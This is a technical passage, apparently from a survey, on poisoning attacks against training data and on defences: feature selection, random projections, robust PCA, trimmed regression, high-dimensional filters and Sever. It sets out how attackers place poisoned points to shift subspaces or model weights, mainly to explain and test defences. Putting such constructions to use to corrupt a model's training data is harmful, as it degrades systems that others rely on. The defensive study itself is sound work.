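Each training set had 300 clean files. Adding 75 poisoned files, 20% of the total, raised LASSO's test error from 2% to 20%, and the errors of the other two methods rose slightly less. Copying random training files and flipping their labels raised the errors much less.

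The choice of features changed well before that. Xiao and colleagues compared the top k features before and after poisoning with an index that corrects for chance:

(rd − k²)/(k(d − k)),

where d is the number of features and r is the number that the two selections share. The index is 1 for identical selections and about 0 for unrelated ones. For example, two random choices of 30 keywords out of 114 share about eight on average, which gives an index close to 0. With less than 5% poison, or at most 15 files, LASSO's index had fallen almost to 0. A different selection isn't always a worse one, because keywords that tend to occur together can stand in for each other. The poisoned files also distort the weights on whatever features remain, and the experiment does not separate the two causes of the higher error.

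Ridge was the most stable of the three. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads its weight over more features, so each training point has less effect on the selection. LASSO copes well with random noise by relying on fewer features, but poisoned points shift the model consistently in one direction, which may be easier when the model uses few features.

The attack worked about as well when the attacker had never seen the training data and used 300 other files from the same source instead. This isn't true of every dataset. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a LASSO problem in which a few poisoned points can cause one particular useless feature to be selected, but which feature depends on the sample. An attacker has to guess the feature without seeing the data, but can find it with access. In the PDF task, the weak points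 seem to be common to files from the same source, so an attacker can find them using another sample.

### Projections that ignore the data

An attacker cannot steer a random projection, but its directions are no more likely to lie near the useful axis than near any other. The table gives the mean squared error on the clean points for the two-axis example, with the poisoned point at (0, 12) and its label at 10.

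| Training data | Error without the poisoned point | Error with the poisoned point |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0 | 0.007 |
| One component, PCA fitted to clean data only | 0 | 0 |
| One component, PCA fitted to all the training data | 0 | 1.007 |
| One random direction, on average | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The random direction does better than the captured PCA but much worse than no projection. It also reduces accuracy somewhat when there is no attack. The poisoned point has an average leverage of 0.54 after random projection, up from 0.22 when it was at (0, 3), so the attacker still gains by moving it further out.

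Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2019), in *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks*, tested a more elaborate version with support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. The researchers multiplied each example by a random matrix, added a random shift to each number in the result and took the cosines. A linear SVM trained on these cosines approximates a common type of classifier with a curved boundary. Since a cosine is never larger than 1, an attacker cannot keep increasing a poisoned point's influence by moving it further away, as they can with a linear random projection.

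The attacker took examples of the class that the defender wants to catch, moved them 40% to 70% of the way towards the centre of the harmless class, and labelled them harmless. The attacker knew how harmless data were distributed but did not know the projection. The table shows how the defence and an ordinary nonlinear SVM on all the features performed when the attacker had altered 20% of the training data. The F-score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and higher is better.

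| Task | F-score with poisoned training data | F-score with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 9 and 1 | 1.4% higher | less than 0.01% lower |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes and trucks | 3.2% higher | 4.6% lower |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), digits 8 and 0 | 5.2% higher | 6.5% lower |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the defence lowers the F-score on clean data by more than it raises it on poisoned data. Judged by F-score alone, it is worth using only if the chance of such an attack is above about 59% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on SVHN. A defender who cares mostly about missed attacks might still want it, since it cut the rate of missed attacks by 13% on CIFAR-10, 10% on SVHN and 2% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, performance began to fall when the number of random features dropped below 40% of the original number, because the projection lost too much useful information.

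Weerasinghe and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for using fewer dimensions, but it gives little support. For a one-class SVM, which learns the outline of a single class, they prove that the weight vector from clean data is at most 1.5√r longer than the one from poisoned data, where r is the number of random features. In their proof, however, the clean weight vector is a weighted average of vectors with r cosines each, so it can never be longer than √r, and the bound holds whatever the attacker does. For two classes, their bound does not depend on r.

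The method also depends partly on the data. Some random projections make the two classes overlap, so Weerasinghe and colleagues drew many and kept the one with the best compactness score. This score is the distance between the centres of the two classes divided by the average distance of the harmless points from their own centre. In the one-class experiments, the selected projections usually led to fewer missed attacks than unselected ones. But the defender has to calculate the score from the training data, including any poisoned points, so an attacker who knows the scoring rule may be able to influence which projection the defender keeps, though not which ones the defender draws.

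## Can the clean subspace be recovered from contaminated data?

Unlike ANTIDOTE, several robust PCA methods have proofs that they find the clean subspace. The proofs assume that the clean points lie in or near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the data. How much contamination the methods can tolerate depends largely on whether the errors are scattered over many points or concentrated in a few.

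### Wrong entries and wrong points

Put the training examples into the rows of a matrix X. If the clean examples lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the clean matrix L has rank k, meaning that only k of its singular values are nonzero. (A singular value is the square root of the sum of squared coordinates along one principal component.) Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, study the case X = L + S, where S is zero except at scattered wrong entries. Their method, principal component pursuit, splits X into the L and S that minimise

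(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) + c·Σ|Sᵢⱼ|,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of L. The first sum favours an L of low rank, and the second favours an S with few nonzero entries.

For an n-by-n matrix, Candès and colleagues prove that setting c = 1/√n almost always recovers L exactly, even if a small fixed share of the entries is wrong by any amount. The rank of L can be nearly proportional to n. But L must not be concentrated in a few rows or columns, and the wrong entries must be in random positions. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to data with a little noise on every entry, where the error in the recovered L is proportional to the noise.

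Corrupted entries at random positions are a poor model of poisoning. An attacker who contributes 1% of the examples corrupts only 1% of the entries, but these fill whole rows of the data matrix. A backdoor patch changes a few entries of each poisoned image, usually the same pixels every time. Principal component pursuit is better suited to errors such as the shadows that Candès and colleagues used it to remove from photographs of faces.

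Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, deal with whole corrupt points. They replace S with a matrix C in which most rows are zero, and minimise

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) + c·Σ|Cᵢ|,

where |Cᵢ| is the length of row i. Outlier Pursuit does not try to restore the corrupt points, since nothing is left to restore when every feature is wrong. It only has to find the clean subspace and list the points outside it. This suits poisoning much better, and the two problems are different enough that, according to Lerman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery*, algorithms for one typically do badly on the other.

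With n clean points and m poisoned ones, Outlier Pursuit provably finds the clean subspace if

m/n ≤ 9/(121μk).

Here μ is the highest leverage among the clean points divided by their average leverage, with leverage computed from the clean points alone. μ matters because a clean point with very high leverage may be the only evidence for some direction, which makes the point look like an outlier.

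For 1,000 clean points with equal leverage in a 10-dimensional subspace, the theorem guarantees recovery from at most 7 poisoned points. No method can guarantee recovery from 100 poisoned points. Suppose the clean points lie along ten perpendicular axes, with 100 on each, and the attacker puts 100 points along an eleventh. Any ten of the eleven axes could then be the clean ones.

In simulations with 400 points and 400 features, Outlier Pursuit recovered the clean subspace despite 100 random outliers when the clean data had rank 20. It tolerated far fewer outliers when they were all copies of one point. Given 220 unlabelled images of handwritten 1s and 11 of 7s, it identified all the 7s as outliers, along with two oddly written 1s.

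### When noise hides the clean subspace

With many features, noise can be much longer than the signal. Suppose the clean data have 10,000 features, noise with standard deviation 1 in each, and a signal with standard deviation 10 along five directions. A typical clean point is about 102 from the centre, but its signal has length about 22. If an attacker supplies 10% of the data, with every point at distance 40 from the centre in the same direction, those points determine the first principal component even though they are closer to the centre than typical clean points.

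Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010), in *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data*, designed high-dimensional robust PCA (HR-PCA) for this setting. It works as follows:

1. Run PCA on the current points and take the first k components.
2. Score these components by the variance of the original dataset along them, ignoring the most distant points in each direction.
3. Remove one point at random, with a probability proportional to the squared length of its projection onto the components.
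4. Repeat, and finally return the components with the highest score.

If poisoned points account for most of the variance along a component, the random removal is likely to eliminate one of them. If clean points account for most of it, the component is already good and gets a high score.

The proof assumes Gaussian noise and a signal whose distribution looks the same in every direction and has few extreme values. Under these assumptions, HR-PCA has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible, so an attacker who controls less than half of the data cannot make the result completely useless. This guarantee is weak. For a normally distributed signal and the suggested settings, the share of the signal's variance that the components are guaranteed to capture works out at about 53% with 1% contamination and 8% with 10%, though actual results may be much better. *Robust PCA in High-dimension*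 (Feng, Xu and Yan, 2012) removed the randomness and made the method much faster, with the same breakdown point.

### The exact limit on poisoned points

None of these methods goes on to train a model. In *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2016) combined subspace recovery with robust regression and worked out exactly when recovery is possible. In their setting, the attacker sees the clean data, knows the training algorithm and its settings, and adds m points with any features and labels. The defender knows k and n, although an underestimate of n is enough.

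Let b be the largest number of clean points that lie in any subspace of dimension k − 1. Without noise, the defender can recover the clean subspace from every possible attack exactly when

m + b < n.

If this holds, the defender can search for any n points that have rank k. At most m of them are poisoned, so at least n − m are clean. That is more than b, so these clean points cannot all fit into k − 1 dimensions and must span the clean subspace. Since the n points have rank k, they all lie in that subspace, and the search has found it.

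If m + b ≥ n, the attacker takes the (k − 1)-dimensional subspace that holds b clean points, adds one direction perpendicular to all the clean data, and puts the m poisoned points in the resulting k-dimensional subspace. This false subspace holds at least n points, as the true one does. The defender cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can be right more than half the time in both cases.

For example, suppose that 1,000 clean points have rank 10 and that the largest number of them in any 9-dimensional subspace is 900.

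| Poisoned points | Points in the true subspace | Points in the best false subspace | Can the defender recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1,000 | 999 | Yes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |

The attacker needs to supply only 9.1% of the finished dataset, because only 100 clean points extend into the tenth direction. If the clean points were spread out so that any ten of them spanned the subspace, b would be 9 and the defender could tolerate 990 poisoned points, almost half of the data. Directions into which few clean points extend therefore help the attacker here too.

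The defender could give up the tenth direction and any useful information in it. With k = 9 and n = 900, the 100 clean points outside the smaller subspace count as outliers, along with the 100 poisoned ones. The defender can then recover the 9-dimensional subspace as long as no 8-dimensional subspace holds 700 or more of its 900 clean points.

### What changes when the clean data are noisy

Noisy clean points do not lie exactly in any k-dimensional subspace, so the defender looks for the n points that fit one best. Liu and colleagues compare two residuals, each the square root of a sum of squared distances:

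- The noise residual measures how far all n clean points are from the true subspace.
- The submatrix residual measures how far n − m clean points are from a wrong subspace, with the attacker choosing both the points and the subspace to make it as small as possible.

The attacker can put all m poisoned points exactly in the wrong subspace, but the defender's search must still include n − m clean points. If the submatrix residual is larger than the noise residual, every wrong subspace fits worse than the true one and the search succeeds. Liu and colleagues prove that otherwise no algorithm can reliably find the exact subspace. Without noise, the condition for success reduces to m + b < n.

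Taken literally, though, the condition can never hold if there is any noise and even one poisoned point. A wrong subspace tilted very slightly from the true one fits the clean points almost as well. If the attacker also leaves out the noisiest clean point, the submatrix residual is smaller than the noise residual.

The argument is still useful if the defender can accept a small tilt in the recovered subspace. If every subspace tilted by more than some angle has a submatrix residual above the noise residual, the search must return a subspace within that angle. In a noisy version of the two-axis example, each of the hundred clean points is 1 from the origin along axis 1 and 0.1 along axis 2, in balanced combinations of signs. One poisoned point, however far away, can turn the retained direction by at most 0.64 degrees, and 25 can turn it by at most 5.8 degrees. With ordinary PCA, a single poisoned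 point at distance 10 along axis 2 is enough to switch the retained direction to that axis.

### Trimmed principal component regression

Finding the right subspace does not deal with false labels, and an attacker can also put poisoned points inside the clean subspace. Trimmed principal component regression (T-PCR) therefore adds a second defence:

1. Find the n points that best fit a k-dimensional subspace, and compute k perpendicular unit vectors that span it.
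2. Project all n + m points onto that subspace, including those that the first step left out, so that each point has k coordinates.
3. Choose the k weights that minimise the sum of the n smallest squared label errors. This ignores the m points that fit worst.
4. Convert the k weights into weights on the original features.

If neither the features nor the clean labels contain noise, the condition m + b < n protects the third step as well. The correct weights fit all n clean points perfectly. For false weights to do as well, they would have to fit at least n − m clean points perfectly, which is possible only if those points lie in a (k − 1)-dimensional subspace. When m + b < n, no such subspace contains that many clean points. In the worked example, an attacker with 100 poisoned points could place them along the tenth direction and make a false weight there fit exactly 1,000 points.

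For clean labels with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, Liu and colleagues bound the average squared difference between the predictions of T-PCR and those of the correct model by

4σ²(1 + 1/√(1 − m/n))² ln h,

with a probability of at least 1 − C/h² for some constant C and any h above 1. For h = 10, the bound is 37σ² without any poison, 39σ² when m is a tenth of n, and 54σ² when m is half of n. It is very loose, since least squares on enough clean data would have almost no error.

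Another weakness of the proof is that its last step treats the clean points left after trimming as a random sample of the clean data, when trimming tends to keep clean points that fit the false weights. Suppose there is one normally distributed feature and half as many poisoned points as clean ones. The remaining clean points could then be the half closest to zero, whose squared values average 0.14 instead of 1. The error on typical clean inputs could be about seven times the error on those points, so the formula may underestimate the error when there is a lot of poison.

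### From exact search to a practical algorithm

An exact search over all groups of n points is impossible for realistic datasets. With 1,000 clean and 99 poisoned points, there are about 10¹⁴³ groups to check. When the rank is low and there is no noise, random sampling takes much less computation. In the worked example, about a quarter of random draws of ten points contain only clean points and span the full subspace, and the defender can confirm a good draw by counting how many other points lie in its span. But the chance of drawing only clean points shrinks exponentially with the rank, and at rank 100 and 50% contamination it is about 1 in 10³⁰.

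Liu and colleagues instead use alternating minimisation for both the subspace and the regression:

1. Pick n points at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Measure how well every point fits, and keep the n best.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the selection stops changing.

The total error over the selected points never rises, so it converges, but not necessarily to the lowest possible value. The theorems about T-PCR cover only the exact search.

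How much this matters depends on where the attacker puts the points. In an earlier example, 25 poisoned points at 1 on axis 1, each labelled −4, reduced the least-squares weight from 1 to 0. Suppose again that every clean point is 1 from the origin along that axis. Fitting a typical random selection of points gives a weight of about 0, which leaves a squared error of about 1 on each clean point and 16 on each poisoned one. The algorithm therefore drops all the poisoned points and finds the correct weight of 1 at the next step.

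If the attacker moves the 25 points to 10 and labels them −10, a typical random start gives a weight of −0.92. The squared error is then 3.7 on each clean point but only 0.6 on each poisoned one, so the algorithm keeps the poisoned points, drops 25 clean ones and settles at a weight of −0.94. The exact search would still return a weight of 1, which fits all the clean points perfectly. Trying many random starts would hardly help, because a start leads to the right answer only if it includes nine or fewer of the 25 poisoned points, and the average start includes 20. A limit on length would prevent this version of the attack, but not one with more points placed closer to zero.

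### Experiments with trimmed regression

Liu and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on synthetic data with 400 features. The poisoned points had the same rank as the clean ones and lay in a subspace that shared half its directions with the clean subspace. With 400 points in total and a rank of 10, the algorithm identified every poisoned point when there were up to 190, but failed at 200. The theoretical limit is 195. Outlier Pursuit began to fail at 20 poisoned points, or 5% of the data.

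The algorithm did not need exact settings. It found every poisoned point when the defender set k anywhere between 10 and 20, as long as n was no higher than the true number of clean points. With a little noise on every entry, it recovered the clean data when there were fewer than 120 poisoned points, while Outlier Pursuit failed in most cases. It took less than 25 seconds on up to 8,000 points.

The experiment on the regression step used 20 features and kept all 20 dimensions, with poison generated by the attack that Xiao and colleagues developed against feature selection. Trimmed regression predicted nearly as well as least squares trained without the poison. Because the experiment did not reduce the dimensionality, trimming alone must have provided the protection.

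Liu, Li and colleagues also ran a test on real data in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (2017). They used a company's web traffic logs to predict whether a website was malicious, with 91 features such as the age of the domain and the number of connections. They trained on data from February, March and July and tested on August. Ridge regression's accuracy dropped sharply once there were more than 4,000 poisoned points, while T-PCR remained almost perfectly accurate until there were more than 10,000.

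Liu and colleagues describe 10,000 poisoned points as 55% of the dataset, which had 18,000 samples. If the poisoned points were among the 18,000, they outnumbered the clean ones, and no method can guarantee recovery at that level. If they were added to the 18,000, they made up 36% of the training data.

Xiao and colleagues had designed the attack against ridge regression and similar methods, so it was not an adaptive attack on T-PCR. The experiment also doesn't compare T-PCR with trimmed regression on all 91 features, so it doesn't show how much the projection contributed.

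### Faster algorithms

Several other algorithms are much faster than the exact search and also have proven guarantees. For some, the guarantees are much stronger when the outliers are scattered than when an attacker lines them up. Hardt and Moitra (2012), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery*, repeatedly draw as many random points as there are features and check whether any of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the outliers are in general position, meaning that none of them is involved in such a sum, then the points that are involved must be clean, and they reveal the subspace.

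With d features, this works whenever the clean share of the data is more than k/d. For 1,000 clean points of rank 10 with 400 features, the defender could tolerate almost 39,000 outliers. Hardt and Moitra give evidence that no efficient algorithm works below that share. But an attacker can take the poisoned points out of general position by repeating one of them.

Lerman and Zhang (2026) need a weaker assumption in *The Sharp Phase Transition of Tyler's M-Estimator for Robust Subspace Recovery*. Tyler's M-estimator is an older statistical method that repeatedly recomputes a matrix similar to the covariance matrix, giving less weight to points far from the origin, with distance measured using the current matrix. Multiplying a point by a constant does not change the result, so an attacker gains nothing by moving a poisoned point further from the origin.

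They prove that it converges to the clean subspace if two conditions hold. The number of clean points divided by k must be at least the number of outliers divided by d − k, and no other subspace smaller than the whole space may hold as many points per dimension. If any ten of the 1,000 clean points span the clean subspace, it holds 100 points per dimension. The method can then tolerate 99 poisoned points anywhere outside that subspace, but 100 on a single line also give 100 points per dimension and break the guarantee. An exact search could tolerate 990. In the worked example, the guarantee fails even before an attack, because 900 points lie in a 9-dimensional subspace, which also holds 100 per dimension.

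Lerman and colleagues studied Fast Median Subspace, which minimises the sum of the points' distances to the subspace instead of their squared distances. It repeatedly runs PCA with each point weighted by one over its distance to the current subspace. They prove that a version of it converges quickly to the clean subspace from any starting point, under conditions that compare the arrangement of the clean points with that of the outliers. A single poisoned point can still take over the retained direction if it is far enough away. In the two-axis example, a point on axis 2 would have to be about 90 from the origin to do this, compared with 10 for PCA. Rescaling all the points to length 1 beforehand would prevent it.

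*Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithm whose guarantee assumes nothing about how the clean points or the outliers are arranged. But the algorithm may leave out more points and return a much larger subspace. With 400 features and clean data of rank 10, the guarantee allows a subspace of up to 351 dimensions, which would leave an attacker hundreds of spare directions.

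Most of these guarantees apply to clean points that lie exactly in the subspace or very close to it. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) includes an algorithm that detects whether a large enough share of the data comes from a low-dimensional subspace, even after an adversary has moved every point slightly.

For data that vary in every direction, *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) greatly reduced the computation needed for robust PCA. Even if an attacker replaces a small share ε of the sample, the algorithm returns a direction along which the clean data's variance is at least 1 − O(ε log(1/ε)) times the maximum, so the loss is only slightly more than proportional to ε. The clean data must have few extreme values, and the number of points must be at least proportional to d/ε², where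 d is the number of dimensions.

The running time is roughly proportional to nd/ε², where n is now the total number of points. A second version reads the data once, without storing them, and needs memory roughly proportional to d/ε. Earlier methods had to store the whole dataset, which takes at least about d²/ε² numbers. For 10,000 features and ε = 1%, this reduces storage from about a trillion numbers to a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. This makes robust PCA feasible for datasets too large to keep in memory. But the guarantee covers only one direction, and a defender who wants to project onto k components needs all k to be reliable.

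## How can a projection reveal poisoned points?

Robust PCA works best when the clean data lie near a low-dimensional subspace. If the data vary in every direction, there is no such subspace, but a projection can still show which points to remove. Poisoned points cannot move the mean very far without adding variance in the direction of the move, and an eigenvector calculation can find that direction.

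### A shifted mean leaves extra variance

Suppose the clean data have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. An attacker places a share ε of the dataset at a distance Δ from the clean mean, all in one direction. The mean of the whole dataset moves by εΔ. By the formula used earlier for attacks on PCA, the variance in that direction becomes

(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)Δ².

To move the mean by 0.5 with ε = 1%, the attacker needs Δ = 50, which adds 24.75 to a variance that would otherwise be about 1.

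With 10,000 features, clean points lie about 100 from the centre. The attacker can give each poisoned point random values in the other directions, so that it also lies about 100 from the centre and passes any check on distance. The top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix still reveals the attack. Even with only 10,000 clean points, chance would raise the largest variance to about 4, far below 25.

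Spreading the poisoned points out does not help the attacker. To move the mean by s, the points must average s/ε along the direction of the shift. The average of their squared distances is at least the square of that average, so they contribute at least s²/ε to the variance. If no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, the defender therefore knows that poisoned points have moved the mean by at most about √(ελ), plus a small term that depends on the clean data. With ε = 1% and λ = 0.1, √(ελ) is about 0.03.

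Poisoned points that do not line up add little variance in any one direction, but they also do little harm. Suppose a million points include 10,000 poisoned ones, each at distance 100 from the centre in its own random direction. Most of their contributions cancel, so their average is only about 1 from the centre, and they move the overall mean by about 0.01. If they all lay in the same direction, they would move it by 1. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore argue that the defender needs to find only the outliers that line up.

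### Medians in many dimensions

With one feature, the median is a good defence. If the clean data is normally distributed, an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the dataset can move the median by only about ε standard deviations. The obvious extensions to many features are much weaker. For example, taking the median of each feature separately allows an error of about ε in every coordinate, which gives a Euclidean error of about ε√d over d features.

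The geometric median, one of the rules in Hoang's theorem, has the same problem. Lai, Rao and Vempala showed this in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016) by putting all the poisoned points at one distant spot, so that they all pull the median the same way. A clean point lies about √d away, in a direction mostly perpendicular to the median's shift. If the median has moved a distance t, only about t/√d of that point's unit of force pulls it back. The forces balance when t is about ε√d, an error no better than that from removing distant points.

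The Tukey median considers the data's projection onto every direction, which keeps its error proportional to ε however many features there are. But nobody knows an efficient way to compute the median in general. Because of the link between shift and variance, the defender can skip most directions and examine only those in which the variance is too high.

### The filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, turned this idea into an algorithm. For clean data that are roughly normal with variance 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

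1. Remove points that are obviously too far from most of the others.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is at most 1 plus a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto that direction. Look for a cutoff beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution would produce.
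5. Remove all the points beyond the cutoff and return to step 2.

A suitable cutoff must exist whenever the variance is too high. The variance is an average of squared distances, so it depends only on how many points lie beyond each distance. If those counts were close to normal at every distance, the small share of poisoned points could not account for the excess variance.

The filter can remove clean points along with poisoned ones. The table shows the result when 1% of the data are poisoned and the defender removes every point at least as far from the centre as the poisoned ones, on either side.

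| Distance of poisoned points along the direction | Shift in the mean | Added variance | Poisoned share of the removed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 24.75 | 100% |

The proof requires at least two thirds of the removed points to be poisoned. The filter would do more harm than good against poisoned points at a distance of 2, but points that close barely move the mean, so the defender can leave them in.

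If the clean data have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the defender cannot predict how many clean points should lie beyond each distance. Diakonikolas and Kane instead score each point by its squared distance from the mean along the suspicious direction, then set all but the highest fraction ε of the scores to zero. They draw a random number between zero and the highest score and remove every point that scores at least that much. On average, each round removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones, so their method is unlikely to remove a fraction of the clean data larger than a small multiple of ε. HR-PCA also removes points at random according to their squared projections.

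### Taking the mean where the variance is low

The direction with the largest variance may have nothing to do with the shift in the mean that the poisoned points cause. Lai and colleagues describe how an attacker can arrange this. With 10,000 features and 1% contamination, the attacker could put a tenth of the poisoned points at +100 and −100 along axis 1, in equal numbers, which adds 10 to the variance on that axis without moving the mean. The attacker could put the rest at 30 along axis 2, where they add 8 to the variance and move the mean by 0.27. The top component is then axis 1, which is perpendicular to the shift.

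The filter handles this by repetition, since axis 2 becomes the top direction once the points on axis 1 are gone. Lai and colleagues instead start from the directions with low variance:

1. Remove distant points or reduce their weight.
2. Compute the principal components and divide them into a high-variance half and a low-variance half.
3. Within the low-variance half, accept the ordinary mean.
4. Project all the points onto the high-variance half and repeat the procedure there.
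5. When only one dimension is left, take the median.

The low-variance half is safe because the attacker can add only a limited amount of variance in total. After the first step, the poisoned points lie at most about √d from the centre, so they add at most about εd to the sum of the variances over all d directions. They can therefore add more than 2ε to the variance in at most half of the directions. In the low-variance half, they add no more than 2ε in any direction, so they shift the mean by at most about √(ε × 2ε), or 1.4ε.

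As described earlier, poisoning is easier in directions where the *clean* data barely vary. But if the *whole* dataset, including any poisoned points, barely varies in a direction, that is evidence that poisoning hasn't moved the mean much in that direction.

Each repetition halves the number of dimensions, so about 13 repetitions are enough for 10,000 features. The errors from different repetitions are perpendicular, so their squares add up, and the total error is about √13 times that of a single repetition. In general, the total error grows as √(log d) instead of √d, where d is the number of features.

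The following table compares the methods for normally distributed data with variance 1 in every direction. The last column is for 10,000 features and ε = 1%, ignoring constants.

| Method | Growth of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing distant points, the median of each feature or the geometric median | ε√d | 1.00 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala's recursion | ε√(log d) | 0.03 |
| Filter | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.02 |
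| Tukey median, impractical to compute | ε | 0.01 |

The figure for the recursion applies only if the attacker adds points without deleting any clean ones. If the attacker also deletes clean points, the error grows by a further factor of √(log(1/ε)), according to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016). The filter's guarantee already covers deletion.

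### Tests on synthetic data and a genetic map

The proofs did not show whether the filter would work in practice. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a direct implementation was so conservative that it often removed no outliers. They changed the filter to measure distances from the median of the projected points instead of the mean, because the poisoned points may have moved the mean. They also made it adjust the cutoff until each pass removed between half and one and a half times the share ε, so the defender needs a reasonable estimate of ε.

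They tested the new version on normally distributed data with 100 to 400 features and 10% contamination, using 1,000 points per feature. The errors of the ordinary mean, distance pruning and the geometric median grew with the number of features, as did those of RANSAC, a method that fits random subsets of the data. The filter was almost as accurate as the mean of the clean points. Lai and colleagues' method also did far better than the simpler ones, though not as well as the filter.

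A defender who wants to run PCA needs the covariance matrix as well as the mean. The covariance is an average of products of pairs of features, so the defender can filter those products in much the same way. The filter then has to look for excess variance in the products, which involves fourth powers of the data. With 5% contamination and up to 100 features, the filter's error exceeded that of the clean sample by about 0.0001 at the higher dimensions, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the recursive method.

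In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues also tried this version on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Novembre and colleagues had shown in 2008 that the first two principal components of these data resemble a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial points to a 20-dimensional version of the data, which distorted the map beyond recognition. After filtering, PCA recovered most of the map. Among the other methods they tried, only the recursive one produced a meaningful map, and it was somewhat more skewed.

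The filter also removed some real people from the dataset, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, so they looked like outliers among the many Western Europeans. A filter that detects small groups of points with a combined effect cannot distinguish a poisoned group from a genuine minority.

### Filtering gradients instead of features

A filter that examines only features cannot detect false labels. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, solve this by filtering the training points' gradients, which depend on both the features and the labels. Their method, Sever, can be added to an existing training procedure:

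1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the trained weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove points with high scores and train again, repeating until the variance is low enough.

Ordinary training stops when the gradients of all the points, clean and poisoned, add up to zero. If the poisoned points have pulled the weights away from where the clean data would put them, the clean gradients do not add up to zero, and the poisoned gradients must cancel the remainder. Since there are fewer poisoned points, their gradients must be larger on average. Those gradients must also point in a consistent direction, so they add variance along that direction, just as poisoned points do when they shift a mean.

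Trimming by label error failed to remove the poisoned points in an earlier example, which had 100 clean points at a distance of 1 from the origin on a single axis, with a correct weight of 1, and 25 poisoned points at 10 with the label −10. Least squares on all 125 points gives a weight of −0.92. The gradient is then −1.92 for each clean point and 7.69 for each poisoned one, which gives scores of 3.7 and 59. Removing the 25 points with the highest scores leaves only clean points, and the next fit returns the correct weight of 1. The poisoned points score highest despite their small label errors because the gradient multiplies each error by the point's coordinate, which is large for these points.

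Hoang's attack on the geometric median uses poisoned points whose gradients are zero at the attacker's target weights. It does not work against Sever, which trains with an ordinary average. Zero gradients add nothing to that average, so training can stop at the target weights only if the clean gradients cancel out there.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that at Sever's final weights, the average gradient over the true distribution is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any error left by the training procedure. Here σ² is the largest variance of the clean gradients in any direction, at any weights the model could reach. The bound does not depend on the number of features, d, but more features require more data. For linear regression, the theorem requires a number of points proportional to d⁵/ε².

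The experiments used a simpler version, which removed a fixed share of the points in each of a few rounds. One task was to predict the activity of candidate drugs from 410 features, with 3,084 training examples. The researchers added 10% poisoned points, designed to make ridge regression predict zero for every input. Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 without poison. The other defences, which included removing the points with the largest distances, label errors or gradients, had errors of 1.51 to 2.33. Most of them did worse in these tests than removing nothing, because they mainly removed clean points.

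The other real task was spam filtering, with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. The researchers used an attack designed against other defences and varied its settings. With 1% poison, the most harmful version raised Sever's error from 3% to 7.3%, while the other defences' worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

At 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5% under one attack. The first round of filtering missed some poisoned emails because the trained model's predictions matched their false labels, which gave them zero gradients. After that round removed other poisoned emails, the retrained model's predictions no longer matched those labels, and the missed emails' scores rose. For the six attacks that did well against two rounds of filtering, a third round brought the error down to 7.4% or less.

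These experiments favoured the defence in two ways. The researchers knew how many poisoned points they had added and used that number to decide how many to remove. They also chose the penalty on the weights using uncorrupted data, which a real defender may not have.

### What the defender must know about clean data

The filter can detect excess variance only if the defender knows how much variance to expect. Real data often have a few directions with naturally high variance, which the filter would wrongly flag. Diakonikolas and colleagues list this as a limitation of Sever, whose guarantee becomes weak if the gradients naturally vary a lot in even one direction.

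A defender can first estimate the clean covariance with the fourth-power filter and rescale the data so that every direction has variance 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, estimating the covariance of d features takes a number of points proportional to d²/ε², compared with d/ε² for the mean. For 10,000 features and ε = 1%, d²/ε² is a trillion and d/ε² is 100 million. Reducing the number of features beforehand can therefore make filtering practical, even though the filter's error does not grow with dimension.

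With fewer points, chance variation in the clean data can hide a larger attack. In the example with 10,000 points and 10,000 features, clean data could have a variance of 4 in some direction, which is 3 more than expected. The defender could then miss a shift of about √(0.01 × 3), or 0.17.

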